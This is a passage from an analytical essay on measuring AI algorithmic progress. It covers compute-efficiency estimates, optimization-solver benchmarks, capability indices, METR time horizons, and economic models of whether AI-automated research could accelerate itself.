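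Shared progress raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Meanwhile, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This agrees with the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains in predicting text.

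The 5,000-fold increase in compute depends heavily on the two models at its ends. That weakens the argument that compute explains nearly all the improvement at the frontier and that new methods therefore added little that the estimates miss. The first model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which took at least ten times as much. The last is GPT-4.5, at $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, an outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues acknowledge is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which would be about 13-fold over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

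Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the uncertain estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the top-scoring model. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the rise in the logit of the score:

| Factor | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

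Compute is still the largest factor in the second comparison, but the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 looks wrong. The paper gives $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, about 19 times the $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ that follows from the model's 37 billion active parameters. Mertens and colleagues multiply training tokens by the number of parameters, and they appear to have included parameters that this mixture-of-experts model doesn't use for each token. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would contribute only about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in the logit, and better methods and data would explain most of the gain.

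The factor of 7.5 for shared progress also depends on the sample. Applying the same formula to the paper's separate results for ten major developers gives about 51 for the larger half of their models, which are closer to the frontier, and 1.7 for the smaller half. Each half contains only 61 models, so neither factor is precise, but together they show that 7.5 is not a stable estimate.

The study also couldn't detect most of the innovations that might unlock new abilities. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on inference compute. When they added the ten excluded models, including o1, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, five months before GPT-5, which Epoch AI regards as an exception to the trend of ever larger training runs. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure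 whether a model can read a long document or use a browser.

The study is more informative about Whitfill's criticism. It confirms his argument that developers differ greatly in efficiency. Developers of larger models also appeared somewhat less efficient, a pattern that would make the standard estimates too high, although this result wasn't statistically significant. But the period effect remained after Mertens and colleagues controlled for the developer. The 7.5-fold gain between the midpoints of the first and last periods comes to about 3.5-fold a year, close to the standard rate and far above 12%. However, a yearly average describes this gain poorly, because all of it had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024.

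The study also shows how catch-up rates can overstate shared progress. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific techniques contributing about equally. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as a company-specific technique, so part of the 50-fold fall probably reflects compute that someone else had already used.

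### A lower bound on what?

Saying that total progress exceeds the measured savings requires a way to add new abilities to savings in compute. There is no agreed way to do that, and for some abilities no finite amount of training compute is equivalent. Hernandez and Brown noted that, far enough back in time, the alternative to any modern method is brute-force search, and the gain over brute force is astronomically large. Measured against that, 44 is certainly a lower bound, but an uninformative one, because 1 is also a lower bound. They thought gains that large "might not have much meaning" and recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

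Even the compute savings don't have a single rate that a lower bound could apply to. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes a computer vision study in which the halving time varied tenfold with the level of performance. A statistical model can average the rate over levels, but the average may be much higher than the rate at some of them. In one version of Scher's analysis, the compute needed fell only 1.15-fold a year at one threshold, so "at least threefold a year" would be false there even if true on average.

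An estimate can also understate total progress without persistently understating the growth rate. Suppose methods improved 2.7-fold a year from 2012 to 2024, as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, and that the estimate missed a single tenfold gain from reasoning training in the last year. The estimate of total progress by the end of 2024 would be too low by a factor of ten. Averaged over all 12 years, though, including the missing gain would raise the yearly rate only from 2.7 to 3.3. The rate for 2024 alone would be 27, and the rate for 2025 would be 2.7 again. The estimated growth rate is too low only in periods when such gains arrive, and it stays too low only if they keep arriving.

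Hernandez and Brown suggested that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterward. They based this on a comparison with brute-force search, which covers a very long period and is weak evidence about any particular decade.

The standard estimates are lower bounds only in two limited senses. An estimate that covers only pre-training leaves out gains from post-training, so it is a lower bound on the total efficiency gain if the pre-training figure is accurate. And all efficiency estimates are incomplete, because some abilities that people value count little or not at all in them. It doesn't follow that progress must be faster than the published 3- or 10-fold a year, because the errors that inflate those figures could be as large as the gains they omit. As a cautious minimum for all training, the lower end of Ho's interval, 2-fold a year, is a better choice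 than his central estimate of 10-fold, though Ho thinks there is some chance that even 2 is too high.

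## Measuring new abilities without converting them to compute

New abilities and compute savings can be reported side by side instead of being added together, which would require a common unit. Researchers who study optimization software have long reported both how much faster new programs solve old problems and how many problems only the new programs can solve. They have an advantage over AI researchers because they can run a program from 2001 on a modern computer and see where it fails.

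### Problems that only new solvers finish

Optimization solvers search for the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to assign crews to flights. In a linear program, every cost and constraint is a linear formula and the quantities can take any value. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, since an airline can't send half a crew. Mixed-integer programs are much harder to solve because the solver usually has to search a large tree of possible choices.

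Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020. They ran both generations on the same modern computer and took the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs. Computers had also become about 20 times faster, which gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

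The factor of 50 applies only to the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations of solvers solved within 24 hours. In MIPLIB 2017, the newest of the three problem collections in the study, 149 of the 240 problems were still unsolved after a day with any of the old solvers. At least one new solver finished 123 of those in under ten minutes.

It is tempting to combine the two results by counting each failure as if the old solver had finished exactly at the time limit, or at some multiple of it. Koch and colleagues did this for MIPLIB 2017 to show what goes wrong:

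| Time limit | Time charged for a failure | Resulting "speed-up" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 37 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 335 |
| 24 hours | 10 days | 1,647 |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 8,125 |

All four numbers describe the same programs on the same problems. A researcher can get almost any speed-up by raising the limit or the penalty, much as a compute-equivalent gain can take almost any value near the old method's ceiling. Koch and colleagues therefore report two results: a 50-fold speed-up on problems that both generations solved, and the share of the collection that only the new solvers could solve, which was 62%.

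A time limit can also hide progress. Hernandez and Brown looked at a 21-year record of speed-ups in linear programming software that capped running time. Older, weaker solvers probably hit the cap more often, which made them look faster than they were and the reported speed-up smaller than it really was. The man who compiled the record headed Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, and had an incentive to show large gains.

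Given enough time and memory, the old solvers finished every linear program in Koch's tests that the new ones did. By the unlimited-compute test, better linear programming software therefore reduced the compute needed for results that were already possible. On mixed-integer programs, however, the old solvers needed between 2 and 24 hours for only 14 problems, so they usually either finished fairly quickly or not at all. A few more days of running time would probably have solved few of the 149.

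Koch and colleagues also tracked the progress made on one linear program with about 29 million variables. No solver could handle it when researchers published it in 2008. In 2009 one solver took 139 days. About ten years later, modern software on a much larger machine took 16.5 hours, which was about 200 times faster. They describe the first year's progress, from unsolvable to solved, as infinite. Mixed-integer problems go through similar stages. The first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time, and once a problem is easy, most further gains come from hardware.

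The number of newly solvable problems depends on which problems people collect. Problems tend to enter a collection because they were hard for existing solvers, and developers then tune later solvers on them. Users also tend to formulate problems in ways that current solvers can handle. As a result, a 2017 collection suits 2020 solvers better than 2001 solvers.

Counts of solved problems can also separate the contributions of software and hardware without using a speed-up. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap" experiment in their 2024 study of language models. The experiment tested SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on computers from about 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that two decades of better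 algorithms contributed about as much as two decades of better computers.

Optimization software has kept improving since Koch's comparison. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics chips, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that these chips now help solve linear programs.

### Gains at a fixed training budget

A benchmark score already counts solved problems. To measure better methods with it, researchers have to hold the training budget fixed, as Koch held the computer fixed. The index model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, $C = k \ln F + b$, allows this because, if the training budget $F$ stays the same, a year's change in capability $C$ is the change in $b$.

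The paper's two main rates, a sixfold yearly fall in compute and a yearly gain of about 0.3 points at constant compute, come from the same data, but the second is less sensitive to the slope $k$. Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated both with the slope from each generation of Llama models:

| Source of the slope | Slope $k$ | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute at fixed capability |
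|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 points | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 points | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 points | 20× |

The gain in points varies by a factor of about 1.5, while the fall in compute varies by a factor of 5. Converting points to compute means dividing by the slope and exponentiating, which magnifies any error in the slope. With statistical error included, the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year for the gain and 1- to 50-fold for the fall in compute.

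An appendix contains a more direct test that doesn't need the slope. Ho, Denain and colleagues chose a reference training-compute budget and a model near it that had been at the frontier when it came out. They looked at later models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of that budget, kept those that set a new record for the group, and fitted a line to their scores over time. Across 19 reference budgets, from about $10^{23}$ to $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year. The median was about 0.4 points a year, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

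Comparing models at equal compute uses only scores from real models, so it doesn't require estimating the result of a training run that nobody did. But it needs several models with similar compute budgets, which are scarce. The two largest reference budgets had only three models each. Some budgets are only about 25% apart, so many of the 19 results share models. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust their main estimate slightly more than this comparison, and they had too little data to test whether better methods add more points at larger budgets. If they do, a gain in points must be reported with its compute budget, just as a compute-equivalent gain must.

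### Why points stay finite, and what they depend on

Measuring the gain in points compares two scores at one budget, so it avoids infinite ratios and doesn't require knowing where the old method's curve levels off. In the earlier invented example, the old method scored 61.2. A technique that scored 69.9 had a compute-equivalent gain of 3 million, while the gain for one that scored 71 was undefined. In points, the two gains are 8.7 and 9.8.

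The drawback is that the answer depends on the scale. The Rosetta Stone index sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and uses the same test to set the size of a unit. The same gain on a scale can raise a model's score a lot on one benchmark and very little on another, depending partly on how close the model already is to the benchmark's difficulty. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and steepness 4, for example, improving from 2.0 to 2.3 raises a model's score from 50% to 77%, while improving from 1.0 to 1.3 raises it from 2% to 6%.

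The choice of benchmarks matters too. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. Ho, Denain and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random share of their benchmarks, and the growth of the frontier stayed close to its original 0.55 points a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests that noise in the selection has little effect, but it is weaker evidence that no important kinds of benchmark are missing, because a random subset of a set that leans toward mathematics and reasoning leans the same way.

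An ability that no benchmark in the index tests doesn't raise a model's score, and even one that is tested may raise it less than expected. The index includes benchmarks with images, but its statistical fit uses only scores that exist. A text-only model has no scores on those benchmarks, so it isn't penalized for being unable to see pictures. Ho, Denain and colleagues also left out models with scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, so the index misses much of the benefit of tools.

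Since index points mean little to most readers, the paper also converts them into time horizons. METR measures how long a task takes skilled people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Across the models that have both measurements, the fitted relation is

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

On this conversion, GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. A gain of 0.3 points a year at constant compute would roughly triple the horizon each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider such conversions fairly speculative, although the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

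Time horizons solve one of the main problems with efficiency estimates, which is the need for an earlier model that could do the same task. Researchers need only people who can do the task, so they can score a model on the day it comes out, even if it is the first to complete a four-hour task.

### Two requirements that can't replace each other

Economists who study AI progress want to know both how capable a model is and whether AI systems could speed up the research that improves them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when this would lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

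Many models of this process combine all research into one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds that implausible, so he divides research into many tasks and measures two things:

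- efficiency is how much research output a unit of inference compute produces on the tasks that AI can do;
- capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

People do the remaining tasks. Let $L$ be the number of human researchers, $X$ the amount of AI labor measured in researcher-equivalents, and $\alpha$ the share of tasks AI can do. Efficiency raises $X$, because the same chips then do more work. As long as $\alpha$ is no greater than $X/(L+X)$, research capacity is

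$$R = \left[\alpha^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Above that point it is simply $L + X$. The constant $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61. With that value, the formula gives these capacities, as multiples of what the human researchers would achieve alone:

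| AI labor per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labor raises research capacity from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still do the other half and their work limits the total. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Even with unlimited compute, capacity could not exceed 5.9.

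If AI supplies only ten researchers' worth of labor for each person, expanding its share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds no labor. The same chips spread their work over more tasks, and the total stays at 11 researchers' worth, counting the person. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers, while a larger share of tasks only gives the existing ones more kinds of work.

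### From task length to a share of research

Nobody has a public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model development work into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but it published only totals. Tadepalli therefore estimated the share from METR's time horizons, using four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a research task is the time a human expert needs to do it.
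2. A model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Each task counts in proportion to its length, so a ten-hour task has ten times the weight of a one-hour task.
4. For tasks longer than four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than $T$ falls as a power of $T$, in proportion to $T^{-\theta}$.

Together these mean that the share of work only people can do falls as $h^{-\theta}$, where $h$ is the model's time horizon. Tadepalli estimated $\theta$ at 1.31 from METR's human completion times. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining work ($1 - 2^{-1.31}$). If people still had to do half of all the work, one doubling would lower their share to 20% and a second to 8%.

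This method turns an observable trend into the number the model needs, but it rests on little data. METR's suite has 96 tasks with suitable human times, and only 15 are longer than four hours. When Tadepalli included tasks longer than one hour, $\theta$ fell to 0.52, and each doubling automated only 30% of the remaining work. METR also chose its tasks to test models, so their lengths may not match how researchers divide their time. Unlike much research, most of the tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and few need outside context.

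The second assumption is also too simple. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the model fails many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

### The two return ratios

AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. For progress to accelerate without more chips or staff, efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough to overcome this. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios, each of which must be greater than 1:

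$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\theta\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}.$$

Here $g_E$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_R$ the growth rate of research input, and $g_h$ the growth rate of the time horizon. The factor $s$ is the part of horizon growth that comes from better methods rather than more training compute. The rates are logarithmic, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

For research input, he used the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 0.86 a year. For efficiency, he took a weighted average of four published rates. He gave half the weight to the threefold yearly fall in the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, after removing hardware gains. He split the other half equally among the 2024 language model estimate, a similar estimate for computer vision, and the small part of Gundlach's gains that doesn't depend on scale. The average is 0.92, or a 2.5-fold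 improvement a year. For the time horizon, he used METR's doubling time since 2023, 131 days.

The efficiency ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to sustain the next doubling. The capability ratio is 3.45, so each doubling raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research capacity about 11-fold, although research capacity would reach that limit only with unlimited AI labor.

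Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws. He considers this result more robust, and it holds under some large changes to the inputs. Anson Ho's guess that compute requirements fall tenfold a year covers training rather than inference, but substituting it would raise the efficiency ratio only to 2.7, still below the other ratio of 3.45. Whether the efficiency ratio exceeds 1 is much less certain, because using only the part of Gundlach's gains that doesn't depend on scale would reduce it to about 0.1.

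The capability ratio of 3.45 is uncertain. Using the lower value of $\theta$ would reduce it to about 1.4, as would setting $\sigma$ to zero, the low end of Tadepalli's range for it. Doing both would reduce the ratio to about 0.5. The median across his draws is 2.0.

The capability ratio also depends on compute conversion through $s$, the share of METR's trend due to better methods rather than larger training runs. Tadepalli took his value for $s$, 0.46, from a study that assumes the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute. The ratio therefore relies on an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, even though it is supposed to measure something else. If a new ability raised the time horizon without changing the estimated efficiency, this method would attribute part of the gain to compute growth.

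### Is better work a form of efficiency?

If a model writes better code at the same cost, most people would call it more capable, and Eth and Davidson classify it that way. Tadepalli instead counts the improvement as efficiency if AI could already do the task. He assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so an AI that does the task very well is equivalent to one that does it adequately for less.

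This assumption works best when software can check the result. Suppose a program can recognize a correct answer and each attempt is independent. A model that succeeds on a task 60% of the time then needs 1.67 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 95% of the time needs 1.05, so the improvement cuts the inference needed by a factor of about 1.6. OpenAI's verifier worked on the same principle.

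Without a reliable check, nobody knows which of the weaker model's answers to keep. An extra attempt may then add little, and the better model could be worth far more than 1.6 times as much. For example, the evidence that a research direction was the right choice may arrive months later, and many mediocre suggestions are a poor replacement for one good one. Tadepalli objects to models of research that make the same substitution with whole researchers. He argues that it is easier to accept within a single task, which is true, but some single tasks contain most of the difficulty.

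He acknowledges the most important case, in which AI systems become better than the best people at choosing research directions. His model would treat this only as an efficiency gain on that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which other forecasters consider central.

The definition also doesn't quite match the data. Tadepalli's main efficiency figure is the fall in price for a fixed GPQA score. When a model does a task better than any earlier model could at any price, his definition counts the improvement as efficiency, but a fixed-score price series can't record it until another model matches it. New abilities are therefore still hard to measure, but the problem is now on the efficiency side of his model instead of the capability side.

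If the measured rate is too low for this reason, so is the efficiency ratio. That ratio is only just above 1, so a modest correction could change his conclusion about whether the condition holds comfortably. Reversing the order of the two ratios would take a much larger correction, since at the baseline, efficiency would have to improve about 19-fold a year to match capability.

Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress could prioritize slowing efficiency gains, because efficiency is the tighter constraint. Under his definitions, such a policy would also have to cover improvements in the quality of work AI already does, which companies would probably describe as making their models more capable.

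### Capability as a result of efficiency

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two ideas but connects them differently. It defines algorithmic efficiency $A$ as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Capability $C$ is a separate variable, measured with an index such as Epoch's. Better algorithms and more training compute raise $C$, and higher $C$ helps researchers find better algorithms.

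They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. With training compute and staff fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\; \varepsilon_{C, A} > 1.$$

Here $\dot A$ is the rate at which algorithms improve. The first term describes how past discoveries affect the difficulty of finding new ones, and it is usually well below 1. The second describes how better algorithms lead to more capable models, which in turn lead to better algorithms.

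Because the links in that loop multiply, a strong one can make up for a weak one. Even if better algorithms raise capability only slightly, the loop can still be strong if capability helps research a lot. In Tadepalli's model, however, the slower of the two requirements sets the long-run pace, and progress on the other can't make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues treat bottlenecks as reasons why a link may weaken over time, whereas Tadepalli builds one into the way research tasks combine.

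One of their examples shows how a link can weaken. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 cuts the total by a factor of just under 2, and further improvements to it can't push the total reduction past 2. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also began to help with the other process.

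The two models also use different kinds of compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure the training compute needed to produce a model, while Tadepalli measures the output of inference compute once the model exists. With reasoning training, the two can move in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the compute needed to reach GPT-2's prediction loss as a simple measure of $A$, and say it fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Because this measure is tied to GPT-2, $C$ has to account for everything that later models learned to do.

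But one index of capability may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. AI could become very good at optimizing code, where a program can check each result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to judge. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate while broad capabilities and economic output did not. A single index would hide this if its benchmarks overrepresented checkable tasks.

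In their rough calibration, which uses Epoch's index, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Company reports of how much AI helps their engineers suggest that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though this figure seems to be rising. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said the most uncertain link is the effect of capability on algorithmic progress. Stretching the index would change both percentages without affecting the comparison, but a different mix of benchmarks could affect it.

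This result and Tadepalli's do not really conflict, even though one puts the condition below its threshold and the other slightly above it at baseline. Both have wide uncertainty, and they rely on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues need an estimate of how much a better model helps researchers, whereas Tadepalli can use historical trends after making many assumptions about tasks.

### What the measures make of reasoning training

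OpenAI's o1 is a useful test of these measures because it probably used only slightly more training compute than GPT-4o. Comparing the two models therefore comes close to changing the method while holding the budget fixed. These are the results, with horizons calculated from the index conversion rather than measured by METR:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-equivalent gain on GPQA Diamond | – | – | About 9× |
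| Problems solved on the AIME 2024 competition | 9% | 79% | 70 percentage points |
| Rosetta Stone index | 1.77 | 2.28 | 0.51 points |
| Time horizon implied by the index | 7 minutes | 46 minutes | About 6.6× |

The AIME result resembles Koch's mixed-integer problems because letting GPT-4o answer many times hardly helped. o1 solved many more AIME problems, which we can see without extrapolating.

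The index gain of 0.51 points is about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Converting it to training compute gives a factor of about 13 with the Llama 2 slope and about 70 with the Llama 3.1 slope. Both exceed the factor of 9 estimated from GPQA, partly because the index includes competition mathematics, where reasoning helped most. The gain in points is more stable than the compute factors, but none of these figures account for o1's longer answers.

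In Tadepalli's terms, reasoning training was mostly a gain in capability at first. It expanded the share of tasks AI could do by adding long problems that GPT-4o usually failed. On questions GPT-4o could already answer, a model that writes about ten times as many tokens would usually be less efficient. His formula can't be used to estimate the size of the expansion, because it applies only to time horizons above four hours, and o1's implied horizon was under one hour. Later reasoning models made the same results cheaper, which he would count as efficiency.

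Cunningham and colleagues would record o1 as a rise in both $A$ and $C$, since it matched scores that an ordinary model would have needed more training compute to reach, and also set new highs. It probably did not raise broad capabilities as much, since it did little for writing.
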